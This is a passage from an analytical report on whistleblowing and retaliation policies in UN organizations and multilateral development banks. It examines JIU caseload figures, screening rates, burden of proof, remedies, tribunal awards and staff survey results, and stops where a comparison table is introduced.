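An organization needs a register of complaints, with the date of each step, to know whether it is meeting its deadlines. Seven organizations had no written rule requiring one. Five of them said they kept records anyway, but the other two, the ITU and the World Tourism Organization, did not. Another six required a record of retaliation complaints but not of misconduct reports.

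The oversight offices of the 23 organizations told the JIU that they had received 10,413 misconduct reports from 2012 to 2016. The true number was probably higher, because supervisors and other offices also received reports and mostly had no duty to pass on their figures. Seven organizations, five of them large, could not say how many cases they had investigated.

The other 16 organizations investigated 2,055 cases, or 38 percent of the reports they received. The share of all 10,413 reports is 20 percent, but that figure is easy to misread because the total includes 4,975 reports received by the seven organizations that supplied no data on investigations.

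Even that percentage combines counts of different things. The UN Office for Project Services received 479 complaints but gave the JIU only the 269 that had become cases. The ITU included incidents reported to its security staff. WHO appears to have investigated all 252 of its cases, while UNESCO investigated only 13 of 288. That difference more likely reflects what each organization counted as a report than how diligent its investigators were. At the UN Population Fund, the ethics office counted complainants while the investigators counted the people accused, so one person's complaint against three managers was one case for the ethics office and three for the investigators.

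Only the IMO, UNAIDS and UNESCO had figures in which the number of reports received matched the total settled informally, screened out or investigated. The other 20 organizations could not show what had happened to every report. They had not necessarily lost any cases, since some may have been pending or carried over from an earlier year.

Some organizations could not answer the JIU's questions about retaliation complaints because their ethics officer had changed, even though a single office in each organization received the complaints, which should have made them easier to count. Their records evidently depended on one person's files or memory, which is a good reason for the written rule that the JIU wanted.

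The inspectors' figures for retaliation are also inconsistent. Their table and main discussion give 278 complaints from 2012 to 2016, but two later passages give 292. The organizations' figures in the table add up to 278. That total already includes 14 complaints whose screening result was pending or unknown, so the 292 may count them twice. The number of complaints that went to investigation is 64 in one place and 63 in another. These discrepancies are too small to change any conclusion.

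The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services, which investigates for the Secretariat, now keeps better records of what happens to reports. In 2018 it could not tell the JIU how many of its 2,593 reports it had investigated. For the year to June 2025, it accounted for all 1,036 reports it had received, again excluding peacekeeping. It assigned 241 for investigation, referred or redirected 508 to other bodies, filed 250 for information and was still reviewing 37. These figures don't show whether the other bodies acted on the 508 reports, nearly half the total.

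### What a closure rate hides

Feinstein reproduced the caseload figures that the African Development Bank published for 2007 to 2010. They cover all complaints to the bank's integrity department, not only those from whistleblowers. The closure rate in the table is the number of cases closed divided by the total caseload.

| | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried over from the previous year | 0 | 17 | 27 | 22 |
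| New complaints | 27 | 31 | 13 | 38 |
| Total caseload | 27 | 48 | 40 | 60 |
| Closed after a preliminary inquiry or referral | 3 | 17 | 13 | 17 |
| Closed after a full investigation | 7 | 4 | 5 | 18 |
| Total closed | 10 | 21 | 18 | 35 |
| Closure rate | 37% | 44% | 45% | 58% |
| Still open at the end of the year | 17 | 27 | 22 | 25 |

The rate rose every year, but this alone does not show steady progress. In 2008 it rose even though full investigations fell from seven to four, because the department closed many more cases after a preliminary inquiry or by referring them elsewhere in the bank. In 2009 the rate and the backlog both improved even though the department closed fewer cases than the year before, because only 13 new complaints came in. Over the four years it closed 84 of 109 complaints, 50 of them without a full investigation. Some of those 50 probably did not need one, but the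 figures do not show which.

The closure rate also does not show how long anyone waited. In 2010 the department had 22 old cases and 38 new ones, and it closed 35 of the 60, or 58 percent. The rate would be the same whether it took the oldest cases first, leaving 25 that were less than a year old at the end of the year, or the newest first, leaving all 22 old cases and three new ones.

Feinstein concluded that the bank was not investigating and closing cases promptly. The backlog makes this plausible, but to prove it she would have needed each case's opening and closing dates, because a complaint that arrived in late December and one that has waited since 2007 both count as open at the end of the year.

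The bank's later figures are harder to use. For 2013 it reported 40 ongoing cases but only 11 carried over to the next year. From 2014 to 2017 it opened 149 investigations and completed 85, which suggests a growing backlog, although the bank changed its categories during that time and began to count staff misconduct separately. The bank's ombudsman did publish case times, and the share of cases closed within four weeks rose from 28 percent in 2015 to 99 percent in 2017.

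### What people heard about their own reports

Without access to a register, people who have reported misconduct depend on the organization to tell them what is happening. Eight policies fell short on the JIU's feedback indicator (2.3) because they covered only retaliation complaints, and two others required even less feedback. At the IAEA, feedback was up to the head of oversight. The ITU told complainants when it had referred their case for investigation, but its policy did not require it to tell them the result.

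Cronin and Afifi praised UNICEF for requiring written notice of the outcome, and WIPO for informing people outside the organization as well as those who worked there. When UNRWA did not substantiate an allegation, it gave the person who made it enough information to decide whether to contest the finding, which is more useful than just a notice that the case was closed.

The indicator required feedback only on the outcome and any action taken, so a policy could get full marks on it even if the whistleblower heard nothing for a year. Progress updates at fixed intervals would be easy to add and need not reveal any evidence. They would also help people decide whether to take their concerns outside the organization.

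The development bank policies that Feinstein examined involved whistleblowers at different stages. At the Asian Development Bank, the department concerned decided what to do about retaliation and the whistleblower learned of the decision afterwards. The African Development Bank's policy let the whistleblower accept or reject the conclusions before they were published.

### Publishing the outcomes

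In Recommendation 9, the inspectors asked executive heads to publish an annual report on misconduct and retaliation cases by the end of 2019. The report was to describe the allegations, findings and outcomes, including any disciplinary action, without exposing the people involved. Staff had told the inspectors that rumours about cases were common and usually wrong. One oversight office said that publishing its list of sanctions for the first time had sent a strong message to staff.

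Three organizations already published something similar. UNDP's detailed annual report on disciplinary measures described the misconduct and what the organization had done about it. UNICEF published statistics on cases and sanctions but did not link the sanctions to types of misconduct, so readers could not tell whether it treated similar cases alike. The Secretariat's investigators described individual cases in detail, but in a much longer report that few staff were likely to read.

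UNDP has continued to publish results. UNDP (2026) has a section on the outcomes of investigations in 2025, and an annex on the Executive Board's website lists that year's investigation reports by type of allegation.

Small organizations would find it harder to follow Recommendation 9 without revealing who was involved. In an agency with 300 employees and one retaliation case a year, colleagues may recognize everyone involved from a two-line summary. Such an agency could combine several years of cases, or publish jointly with others. The recommendation also did not cover dates, so an organization could follow it fully without disclosing that its cases took two years. Publishing the median duration and the age of the oldest open case would reveal such delays, and would be unlikely to identify anyone except in the smallest agencies.

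## What protection and remedies could a whistleblower get?

Complainants rarely won retaliation cases, even when the UN organization handled the complaint on time. From 2012 to 2016, people filed 278 formal complaints with 18 organizations, and investigators substantiated 20. The table shows the complaints at each stage of the process, using figures that Cronin and Afifi collected from ethics and oversight offices.

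| Stage or outcome | Number | Share of all complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Formal complaints | 278 | 100% |
| Settled informally | 36 | 12.9% |
| Passed the first screening | 62 | 22.3% |
| Went to investigation | 64 | 23.0% |
| Substantiated | 20 | 7.2% |
| Protective measures granted | 34 | 12.2% |

Ethics and oversight offices turned down 169 complaints at the screening, far more than failed at investigation. Of the 64 cases investigated, investigators confirmed retaliation in 20 and found none in 30, a confirmation rate of 40 percent among the cases they decided. The other 14 had no result because they were still open, someone had withdrawn or dropped them, or the organization could not account for them. More complaints went to investigation than passed the screening because WHO's figures disagree by two. The 34 protective measures are instances, so one person may have received more than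 one.

### The prima facie test

A complaint can fail the prima facie review if it doesn't show a protected activity, harm, or a link between the two. The World Bank's tribunal considers similar points, and Feinstein's summaries of its judgments include an example of each.

In one case, a staff member secretly recorded a conversation with a vice president, and the bank opened an investigation into the recording. The tribunal held that secret recording was not a protected activity, but added that it might be justified if the misconduct would not otherwise come to light. Another staff member reported irregular budgeting. The bank improved its record-keeping as a result, and his vice president gave him an award for his work on the audit. The tribunal dismissed his case, noting that he had not identified any harm to himself. A candidate for a manager's job had reported his supervisor for abusive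 behaviour, but could not show that anyone on the shortlisting committee had known about his reports.

Knowledge is often the hardest thing to show, because the proof is likely to be in other people's emails. Investigators could get those emails, but they usually start only after the complaint has passed screening, so a strict screening can stop a complaint for lack of evidence that only an investigation could have found. This is a good reason to prefer the looser of the two standards in the 2018 review, which requires a reasonable belief that retaliation occurred, over the one that requires the link to be more likely than not.

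Suppose the procurement officer in the earlier example reported the director in September. Investigators asked the director for the bids in October, and in December the director gave the officer a poor appraisal and recommended against renewing the officer's contract. The officer can document the report, the harm and the dates. The request for the bids suggests that the director knew about the investigation, but it doesn't show that the director knew who had prompted it. An ethics office that needed only a reasonable belief would probably pass this complaint, while one that applied the stricter standard might not.

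### Why so few complaints passed

A pass rate of 22 percent could mean that most complaints were weak, that the screening was poor, or both. Some people call any unfair treatment retaliation, and an ethics office should reject a complaint that involves no protected activity. But an office that looks only at the complainant's own papers will also reject valid complaints from people who have little evidence, and the totals don't separate the two kinds of rejection.

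The UN Secretariat passed 16 of its 83 complaints (19 percent) on for investigation, while the FAO, whose oversight office does the screening, passed on ten of 15 (67 percent). Investigators confirmed retaliation in six of the nine Secretariat cases with a known result, but in only three of ten at the FAO. This pattern would fit stricter screening at the Secretariat that let through only the strongest complaints, in which case it probably turned down some valid ones. However, the numbers are small, seven of the Secretariat's investigations had no known result, and the two organizations may have received different kinds of complaints.

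The small organizations passed none of the nine complaints they received, but this could have happened by chance. Even at the average pass rate, the probability that all nine would fail was about one in ten.

Norkus (2015) wrote in a master's thesis, *Whistleblower Protection in the United Nations*, that more than 99 percent of all reports ever made to the UN Ethics Office had failed. The failure rate in the inspectors' figures for the Secretariat was 93 percent for 2012 to 2016, even with unfinished cases counted as failures. Norkus may have included requests that never became formal complaints, which would raise the rate without reflecting how well the office screened complaints.

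Retaliation investigations still appear to be rare. The UN's investigators completed only two at the Secretariat, excluding peacekeeping, in the year to June 2025. But such totals cannot show how well complaints are screened. An outside reviewer could learn much more by re-examining a random sample of refused complaints and counting how many deserved an investigation.

### Appeals against a refusal

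At the end of 2017, seven of the 23 policies allowed complainants to appeal to an ethics official from another organization. Under six of them, the complainant could go to the chair of the Ethics Panel of the United Nations, which consists of eight heads of ethics offices. The head of the UN Ethics Office chairs the panel, so an alternate chair from one of the funds and programmes hears appeals from the Secretariat's staff. Under the seventh, WIPO's, appeals went to the ethics office of the UN Office for Project Services (UNOPS), whose review was final and binding.

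The panel is outside the complainant's organization, but its members are colleagues who review one another's work. An appeal may also produce only a recommendation. Under the Secretariat's November 2017 policy, which the UN still lists as current, staff cannot challenge a recommendation by the ethics office or the alternate chair.

The other 16 policies provided no outside appeal. Specialized agencies told the JIU that their staff could use an internal appeals board and then a tribunal. Management appoints some members of these boards and staff elect the others, so Cronin and Afifi considered the boards neither external nor independent.

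The inspectors also doubted that a tribunal would review a refusal. Tribunals review administrative decisions, and in 2014 the UN Appeals Tribunal held in the *Wasserstrom* case that an ethics office only makes recommendations, which have no direct legal consequences. So an ethics office can end a retaliation complaint without making a decision that the complainant can contest.

According to Norkus, the applicant in that case described how officers of the UN mission in Kosovo took his passport, escorted him home under armed guard and searched his home and car without a proper warrant. Posters with his name went up at the mission's facilities. The Dispute Tribunal called this treatment humiliating and degrading.

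The ruling does not bind the ILO tribunal, which is a separate court. The specialized agencies that use the ILO tribunal may therefore have been right that their staff could get a hearing there.

### Did the appeal figures support the inspectors' case?

In Recommendation 2, the inspectors asked organizations without an outside appeal process to develop options for one by 2020. Two of the figures they cited support this recommendation less strongly than they appear to.

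The Ethics Panel reportedly overturned two of the five refusals it reviewed from 2012 to 2016. One different result would have changed the rate from 40 percent to 20 or 60 percent. People who appeal also probably have stronger cases than people who give up, so the rate would not apply to refusals in general.

The small number of appeals is more striking. The six organizations whose policies allowed an appeal to the panel as of the end of 2017 had rejected 117 complaints at screening from 2012 to 2016, though some may not have offered an appeal for the whole period. Refusal letters included a standard paragraph on the right to appeal, so it is not obvious that complainants failed to appeal because they didn't know they could.

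The inspectors also pointed out that complainants had won 14 of 21 retaliation-related cases (66 percent) at the ILO tribunal, all against organizations without an independent appeal. The JIU chose the cases by searching the tribunal's judgments for references to retaliation, then asked the registrar to verify the list. The list included cases in which retaliation was only a secondary claim, so a complainant could win because the employer had broken a promotion rule, for example, and still lose on retaliation.

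Many of the 21 cases also seem to have had nothing to do with the screening. The ITU had three cases at the tribunal and the UN Industrial Development Organization had one, but neither recorded any retaliation complaints from 2012 to 2016. The ILO had six cases but only three complaints. So at least seven of the 21 cases had no matching complaint from those years that an ethics office could have refused. The 66 percent suggests that these employers treated some of their staff unlawfully, but it is poor evidence that their ethics offices turned down good complaints.

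| Tribunal | Retaliation-related cases, 2012–2016 | Complainant won |
|---|---|---|
| ILO Administrative Tribunal | 21 | 14 (67%) |
| UN Dispute Tribunal | 17 | 8 (47%) |
| UNRWA Dispute Tribunal | 3 | 1 (33%) |
| UN Appeals Tribunal | 31 | 5 (16%) |

Complainants won 23 of 41 cases at the first three tribunals. The inspectors concluded from this that the policies, the practices or the competence of the people applying them were clearly deficient. They gave less weight to the Appeals Tribunal's results. Complainants can be expected to win less often there, because most who appeal have already lost once.

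The argument for an outside appeal is that the one or two professionals who typically staff an ethics office can end a complaint on the basis of documents alone. The inspectors noted that this made these staff the final judges of matters that could disrupt people's lives and careers. A 2014 US appropriations law also allows funding cuts to agencies that do not follow best practices for protecting whistleblowers.

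### Protection while the case is open

Every policy except the ILO's listed several ways to protect a complainant. An organization could suspend the harmful decision, give the complainant a temporary post elsewhere or put them on special leave with full pay. In the procurement officer's case, it could extend the contract until the investigation ended and have another manager write the appraisals, without moving anyone to another post.

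If a whistleblower and the alleged retaliator can no longer work together, one of them has to move. Only the policies of the International Atomic Energy Agency, UNAIDS and WHO provided for moving the alleged retaliator, through reassignment, transfer or special leave. Cronin and Afifi called this a best practice because it disrupts the whistleblower's career less.

Moving the accused instead of the complainant removes the person who has power over the complainant's work and appraisals, and over potential witnesses in the same office. The accused may be innocent, but moving an innocent complainant is no fairer, since colleagues can see a transfer as punishment in either case. The measure is harder to use against the head of a small country office, whom the organization may be unable to replace at short notice.

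The World Tourism Organization's policy went further by allowing the ethics office to recommend specific protective measures if there were reasonable concerns about the safety of a staff member or their family.

Most policies made complainants wait for the screening, but the Secretariat's 2017 policy allows earlier action. If its investigators think someone who reports misconduct is at risk of retaliation, they inform the ethics office with that person's consent, and the office discusses with the person how to prevent it.

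In practice, only three of the 17 people in the personnel cases received interim protection, although the inspectors thought most of the cases called for it. Officials told some of the 17 that they could not help until retaliation had occurred. Some oversight staff went beyond their own policies to help people at high risk, by involving human resources or by warning the accused about the consequences of retaliation. A warning is easy to give, but it can confirm to a suspicious manager that someone has made a report.

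The Secretariat, the UN Development Programme, UNRWA and the World Food Programme accounted for 24 of the 34 protective measures. UNHCR received 33 complaints but had no data on protection, so the true total may be higher. In Recommendation 6, the inspectors asked executive heads to adopt procedures by 2020 for protecting people before retaliation happens, including a risk assessment in each case.

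### The reversed burden of proof

Once the officer's complaint goes to investigation, the main question is whether the contract would have ended anyway. Suppose the director says next year's budget pays for one fewer procurement officer and this officer's recent work was the weakest on the team. The officer points to four years of good appraisals and the timing of the bad one.

Under an ordinary rule, the officer has to prove that they lost the contract because of the report. If the investigators conclude that there is a 60 percent chance the contract would have ended anyway, the officer loses. The officer would also lose if the organization had the burden of proof but only had to show that its explanation was more likely than not, because 60 percent is more than half.

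Seventeen of the 23 policies have a stricter rule that requires clear and convincing evidence. This standard has no agreed percentage, but if it means about 75 percent, the organization does not meet it and the officer wins.

In this example, the result changes only because of the higher standard. The shift in the burden of proof matters more when evidence is missing. If the director never recorded why this particular officer had to go, the organization will struggle to prove its explanation and will probably lose. That gives managers a strong incentive to record their reasons when they make a decision.

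The rule does not protect a job that would have been cut anyway. If the officer's post was on a list of planned cuts dated June, three months before the report, the organization should win, even if the director is glad to see the officer go.

### How investigators applied the rule

Very few oversight offices had substantive experience investigating retaliation with a reversed burden of proof. Most told Cronin and Afifi that they treated these cases exactly like any other misconduct case, and adjusted the final report only if the ethics office asked them to.

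Investigators typically report facts without concluding whether retaliation occurred, so the ethics office reviews the case again and recommends a conclusion to the executive head. Some ethics officers applied the reversed burden of proof themselves at this stage, or sent the report back for revision. This is late to fix the problem, because if the investigators never asked for the list of planned cuts, the ethics officer may have to choose between a finding against the organization that looks unfair and further investigation.

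Legal offices told the inspectors that it was hard to recommend discipline because the evidence might not clearly link the harm to the report. Their hesitation makes sense. In the 60 percent example, the officer wins even though the director would probably have let the contract lapse anyway, and it would be wrong to dismiss the director on that basis.

The inspectors made this harder to see by describing the rule in terms of the accused person's guilt or innocence, writing that investigators should demand more of evidence that points to innocence and less of evidence that points to guilt. It would be fairer for the organization to use the reversed burden only to decide whether it owes the officer a remedy, and to require ordinary proof of misconduct before it disciplines the director.

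In Recommendation 7, the inspectors asked for standard procedures for retaliation cases by 2020, with checklists for investigators. Some organizations outside the UN system already had checklists that covered the burden of proof. Within the UN system, only the Secretariat gave the inspectors a written procedure for reviewing requests for protection.

### A definition that can defeat the rule

GAP argued that the Inter-American Development Bank's 2012 rule contained the right burden of proof but made it useless through its definition of retaliation. The rule made an exception for the "appropriate application" of bank rules, which expressly covered decisions not to renew a fixed-term contract. Another clause excluded actions that were merely "related to" policy considerations or facts other than the person's whistleblowing.

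If the procurement officer worked for this bank, the director could call the decision a budget measure. The bank could then argue that the decision fell outside the policy's definition of retaliation, so it would never have to prove that the officer would have lost the contract anyway. GAP wanted the bank to tie the definition to the burden-of-proof section, so that a manager's stated reason would have to meet that section's test.

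A tribunal might read the rule differently from GAP and hold that a manager who uses a budget rule as a pretext is not applying it appropriately. The clause about related actions is harder to defend, because almost any explanation would have some connection to the decision.

GAP also criticized a change that defined retaliation as action taken to "punish" someone. It described a US case in which a supervisor removed an employee whose disclosures had proved correct. The supervisor said he did it to reduce office tension, not as punishment. US law changed in 1989 so that a whistleblower has to prove only that the disclosure was a cause of the harm.

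In 2011, the year before the Inter-American bank changed its rule, its tribunal awarded an employee $300,000 because the bank had failed to find her equal work after she reported ethical violations by the person she worked for. The bank had not engaged in reprisals in the "classic sense", but the tribunal considered this failure an equivalent wrong. An employee in the same position might have found it harder to win under the 2012 definition.

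### Redress and discipline

If investigators confirm retaliation, the ethics office can recommend redress, but the executive head decides what the person gets. UNRWA's policy had a list of possible remedies that Cronin and Afifi found in no other policy:

- back pay and benefits, including the raises and promotions that the person would probably have received
- legal fees and other costs of pursuing the complaint
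- compensation for other harm, including financial losses
- public recognition that the complaint was well founded and that the person had helped the agency

Back pay alone would not cover everything the officer had lost. Someone who spends a year without a salary may need to borrow money, move or hire a lawyer. Public recognition costs almost nothing and could help a person whose colleagues have heard only the director's side.

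Retaliation can also affect people who never reported anything. UNOPS's 2010 policy let its ethics officer consider whether colleagues had suffered because of their association with a complainant, and recommend measures for them too. In *Kasmani v. Secretary-General* (2009), the UN Dispute Tribunal held that nobody should threaten the jobs or careers of staff who testify before it. The inspectors wanted organizations to consider protecting tribunal witnesses explicitly, as the African Development Bank already did.

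Twenty-two policies provided for disciplining people who retaliated. The exception was UNHCR's, which mentioned discipline for retaliation against outsiders but not against staff. WHO and UNAIDS listed the full range of penalties, from a written censure or a fine of up to three months' salary to dismissal. Listing the penalties makes the threat more credible and gives managers less reason to expect a quiet reprimand. The UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression wanted the possible penalties to include removal from the post and personal liability.

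The inspectors' table of outcomes stops at the finding of retaliation, so it does not show what the 20 successful complainants received or how many of the people responsible faced discipline.

Whistleblowers who go on to the UN's tribunals may not get full redress either. Norkus warned that a case could take years and that caps on compensation could leave a whistleblower with no job and little money.

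### Remedies at the development banks

Under the Asian Development Bank's 2017 policy, the anticorruption office can only recommend a remedy, so the department that chooses it could be the one where the retaliation took place. Feinstein called compliance "a voluntary honor system". A UN executive head also lacks independence, but usually outranks the manager who retaliated and has less reason to protect that manager's decision.

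The Inter-American Development Bank's 2012 rule let its ethics officer recommend "exceptional measures" to reduce the risk of retaliation. It did not require the bank to undo the effects of retaliation, or to provide more than the employee's contract did. Someone whose contract had expired might be entitled to very little. GAP wanted the bank to commit to any lawful measure that would leave the whistleblower no worse off than before.

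Tribunal awards varied widely, as the cases that Feinstein collected show.

| Bank | What the tribunal decided | What the employee received |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-American (2011) | The bank failed to provide equal work, a wrong equivalent to retaliation | $300,000 |
| Inter-American (2014) | A partial win for an employee whom the bank moved out of Haiti after she reported payments to ghost companies | The hardship allowance she would have earned there until her contract ended |
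| World Bank (2016) | The policy protected two employees who gave information to a newspaper | Cancelled discipline, repayment of a 5 percent pay cut and three months' net salary |
| World Bank (2017) | A long delay in providing a reference letter could count as retaliation | $25,000, plus $22,000 for legal costs |
| World Bank (2018) | Too little evidence of retaliation, but no reasonable basis for the bank's decisions | 180 days' pay, plus $30,000 because the bank did not respond properly to an order for documents |
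| Asian (after August 2014) | No fault in how the bank handled a retaliation claim, but damages over a transfer | $35,000, plus $5,000 for legal costs |

In three of the six cases, including the one with the largest award, the tribunal awarded money for something other than retaliation in the ordinary sense. An award is therefore weak evidence that a bank's whistleblower policy worked. None of the tribunals reinstated anyone, including the employee who had worked in Haiti, who had asked to be reinstated. Two of the judges in her case would have awarded her more money.

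In the African Development Bank's only published whistleblower case, the bank's integrity department linked a project employee's dismissal to his fraud report but concluded that his evidence of fraud lacked credibility. It recommended that he resign and receive financial compensation.

Feinstein thought asking the whistleblower to resign appeared to violate his rights. She also argued that he needed only a reasonable belief that there had been fraud, and that the bank should have explained why it found his evidence unconvincing. The bank may have had limited power to keep him in the job, because he worked for the local project unit, not the bank. Resignation with compensation can be a sensible solution if the employee prefers it to returning to hostile managers. But the bank's account mentions neither his wishes nor the amount, and his colleagues would have seen only that he reported fraud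 and then left.

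## Did staff use and trust the channels?

Staff described far more retaliation than the 278 formal complaints on record from 2012 to 2016. In the JIU's survey of late 2017, about 1,900 people said they had suffered retaliation, and 760 of them said they had reported it. Of those 760, 46 percent told their supervisor, the most common choice, and only 26 percent went to an ethics office, although ethics offices handled such complaints in nearly every organization.

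Trust was low too. Of the respondents, 51 percent had full or partial confidence that their organization would handle a misconduct allegation effectively, and 48 percent had full or partial confidence that it would protect them from retaliation.

### Who answered the survey

The JIU sent the survey by email through a contact in each of the 28 organizations and invited all personnel to answer. It had 35 questions, in English and French, and took 13 minutes on average to complete. In all, 15,862 people responded, about a tenth of a workforce of roughly 153,000.

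Respondents chose whether to take part, which could bias the results in either direction. Staff with a grievance have more reason to spend 13 minutes on a survey about whistleblowing, but those who are afraid may not trust a promise of anonymity when the form asks for their employer, grade, contract type, length of service and gender, especially if they work in a small agency.

The ethics offices' records provide a rough check on whether survey respondents were typical of the whole workforce. About 200 respondents said they had reported retaliation to an ethics office. If respondents were typical, ethics offices would have heard from about 1,900 people, nearly seven times the number of formal complaints on record. Part of the gap comes from people who asked for advice but never filed a complaint. The rest suggests that people who had suffered retaliation were more likely to answer the survey.

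Cronin and Afifi nevertheless gave a margin of error of 0.74 percent for the UN system as a whole and called most of the results "highly reliable". Their formula assumes a random sample, but in an annex they describe a convenience sample, meaning whoever was willing to answer. The margin shrinks as more people respond, but it doesn't account for any difference between staff who answered and staff who didn't.

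Response rates also varied a lot between organizations. At the World Food Programme, 18 percent of personnel responded, compared with 2.4 percent at the larger UN Development Programme. The annex lists weights that could correct for this, but the inspectors did not say whether they used them. UNRWA had about 30,000 local staff, but only 10,325 people there had an email account and received the survey. Higher response rates are possible, since 79 percent of UNICEF's staff answered its own most recent survey, while only 10.5 percent answered the JIU's.

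The survey is therefore weak evidence of how common misconduct or retaliation was. It is better evidence of large differences between groups that answered the same questions.

### Whom people told

Forty-five percent of respondents said they had witnessed or known of misconduct in the previous five years, and 47 percent of those said they had reported it. The table shows where people took their reports and how many were at least somewhat satisfied with the response.

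| Channel | Used for misconduct | Satisfied | Used for retaliation | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate supervisor | 59% | 47% | 46% | 46% |
| Middle management | 33% | 33% | 36% | 26% |
| Oversight office | 28% | 47% | 22% | 29% |
| Human resources | 26% | 35% | 35% | 24% |
| Executive head or deputy | 22% | 38% | 29% | 27% |
| Ethics office | 19% | 38% | 26% | 30% |
| Ombudsman | 17% | 36% | 22% | 36% |
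| Staff council | 15% | 47% | 23% | 42% |

Of those who reported misconduct, 4.8 percent did so anonymously, 1.5 percent went to the police, 1.1 percent went to a member state and 0.4 percent went to the media.

The percentages for misconduct add up to 219, so the average person used more than two internal channels. Officials called this "shopping around" and complained that several offices worked on the same allegation. Some people did not understand what each office was for or did not trust any one of them. Others tried a second office because the first had ignored them.

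Satisfaction is an imperfect measure of how well an office did its job. People whose allegations turn out to be wrong may be dissatisfied with even a fair investigation, and supervisors may get the easier cases. But satisfaction with oversight offices was lower for retaliation reports (29 percent) than for misconduct reports (47 percent), and that difference fits the delays and failed complaints in the organizations' own records.

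Although 92 percent of respondents at least partly agreed that they understood what misconduct was, only 57 percent fully agreed that they knew where to report it. In comments that the UN Joint Inspection Unit published with its reply, the organizations objected that staff do not need to know this in advance as long as they can easily look it up. That is reasonable for most employees. However, only about a quarter of the people who reported retaliation used the ethics office, so many either did not find the right office when they needed it or chose to avoid it.

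### Who stayed silent

People with the least job security were the least likely to report. In the table, "non-staff" means consultants, contractors, interns, UN Volunteers and others without staff status, who made up about 45 percent of the UN system's workforce.

| Group | Witnessed misconduct but did not report it | Suffered retaliation but did not report it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-staff | 63% | 68% |
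| Temporary contract | 61% | 68% |
| Headquarters | 58% | 62% |
| General service (support staff) | 57% | 57% |
| Women | 55% | 59% |
| Men | 50% | 60% |
| Permanent or continuing contract | 49% | 60% |
| Field | 49% | 59% |
| Senior management | 38% | 64% |

An organization can get rid of a consultant by not offering another contract, and fewer than half of the policies protected the various groups of non-staff. Senior managers were the most likely to report misconduct but among the least likely to report retaliation against themselves, perhaps because the only person above them they could tell was the one responsible for it.

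In the survey, field personnel reported more often than people at headquarters. This seems to conflict with the personnel cases, in which field staff described serious breaches of confidentiality. Both findings can be true, because the survey missed many local employees who had no work email or did not read English or French.

### Why people said nothing

Respondents who had not reported misconduct could choose more than one reason. The six most common were:

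- They did not trust that anyone would take meaningful action (66 percent).
- They doubted that the organization would keep their report confidential and protect them (56 percent).
- The person involved was senior to them or influential (50 percent).
- They did not think the system was efficient or effective (49 percent).
- They feared for their job or career (41 percent).
- They feared retaliation (39 percent).

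Protection from retaliation alone would not have persuaded everyone to report. If the procurement officer in the earlier example thinks the director will stay in post whatever investigators find, even perfect protection gives the officer little reason to report. Some ethics officers told the inspectors that staff saw only risks in reporting and no benefits. Publishing the outcomes of cases might encourage such staff more than a better retaliation policy would.

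The inspectors sorted the reasons for not reporting into distrust of the system and personal fear. Among people who did not report misconduct, an average of 57 percent cited each of the three distrust reasons, and an average of 43 percent cited each of the three fear reasons. Among those who did not report retaliation, the averages were almost equal, at 54 percent for distrust and 55 percent for fear. Fear seems to matter more once someone has already suffered retaliation, and 58 percent of this group thought that reporting it would make things worse.

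The inspectors based the survey's answer choices on a discussion with 36 people at a meeting of ethics officials. The survey had no substantive open-ended questions, so respondents could not report a motive the officials had overlooked. Some may also have given a more respectable reason than their real one. In their published highlights, Cronin and Afifi stated as a finding that fear and poor handling of cases "yield under-reporting", but the survey recorded only the reasons people gave for not reporting, which are weaker evidence of a cause than that wording suggests.

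### Did UN staff report less than other employees?

Cronin and Afifi concluded that the rate of reporting misconduct in the UN system was well below that in the public and private sectors, because 47 percent of witnesses had reported it, compared with a median of 59 percent in an international survey. The 59 percent figure comes from *Measuring Risk and Promoting Workplace Integrity* (2016), a study by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US membership organization that promotes corporate ethics programs.

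The two surveys covered different periods and different groups of people. According to the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's press release *Workplace Ethics Challenges Vary in Intensity Among Major Economies, ECI Finds*, the international study questioned 13,046 people from online panels in 13 countries about the previous 12 months. The JIU asked about five years. Someone who saw three incidents in that time and reported one could count as having reported, so the longer period may have raised the UN's rate. But the JIU also counted people who knew of misconduct without seeing it, and they have less reason to report it, which may have lowered the rate. The published figures don't show which effect is larger.

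Reporting rates also vary widely around the median. In Ethics & Compliance Initiative (2016), 68 percent of witnesses reported misconduct at companies that mainly supply other businesses, compared with 51 percent at other employers. The rate was 50 percent at large UN organizations and about 40 percent at small and medium-sized ones. A UN shortfall is therefore plausible for the small and medium-sized organizations but much less clear for the large ones.

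The UN's retaliation rate of 12.8 percent probably has a different denominator from the rates of 33 percent in the private sector and 41 percent in the public sector, so the large gap may be misleading. The inspectors quoted all three figures but did not compare them. They described the UN figure as the share of people who had reported misconduct or taken part in an audit or investigation. But if 760 people were 40 percent of those who suffered retaliation, the total was 1,900, and 1,900 is 12.8 percent of about 14,800, which is nearly everyone who took the survey.

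Only about 3,400 respondents had reported misconduct (47 percent of 45 percent of 15,862). If all 1,900 were among them, the retaliation rate was about 56 percent. The true rate was probably lower, because some of the 1,900 may only have cooperated with an audit or investigation. According to the National Law Review's *Ethics Survey Underscores Challenges that Corporate Whistleblowers Face*, the international figure, at least for the private sector, covers only people who reported misconduct. So retaliation at the UN could have been either less or more common than elsewhere.

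The same problem affects comparisons within the survey. Retaliation appears to be rarer among non-staff (8.4 percent) than among international professionals (15.6 percent). If the inspectors divided by all respondents, the non-staff rate may be lower simply because fewer of them reported anything.

### What the 17 personnel cases add

The 17 people in the personnel cases ranged from support staff to directors, and all had reported misconduct or retaliation since 2012. They gave interviews, answered questionnaires and supplied documents. The inspectors then compared what happened in each case with the written policy.

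All 17 thought they had a duty to report. Most said they would report again but would ideally bypass the usual channels, perhaps by going directly to someone with the power to act. Almost all described a severe emotional toll, and two had needed medication.

Retaliation followed in all but one of the cases in which someone had reported a more senior person, but in only one of the three that involved someone of the same or lower grade. Seniority probably increases the risk, but these cases cannot show by how much, because someone who reported a director and suffered no retaliation had little reason to come forward.

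The organizations complained that the review gave these accounts too much weight. The UN Joint Inspection Unit replied that at least two sources of data supported each recommendation and that no recommendation depended on the 17 cases. This is a good defence of the recommendations, but it is less convincing for the passages on the emotional effects of retaliation, which rely almost entirely on the 17 people's unverified accounts.

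### Did better policies go with more reporting?

The JIU rated the written policies and surveyed the people they covered, so it could have tested whether the ratings and survey answers were related. Its tables break down the answers by size of organization, location, grade, contract, length of service and gender, but not by policy score. The table here combines the ratings with the survey results for a crude comparison. Its first row shows the average number of full marks out of 22, counting the Secretariat's score for each organization that used its policy.

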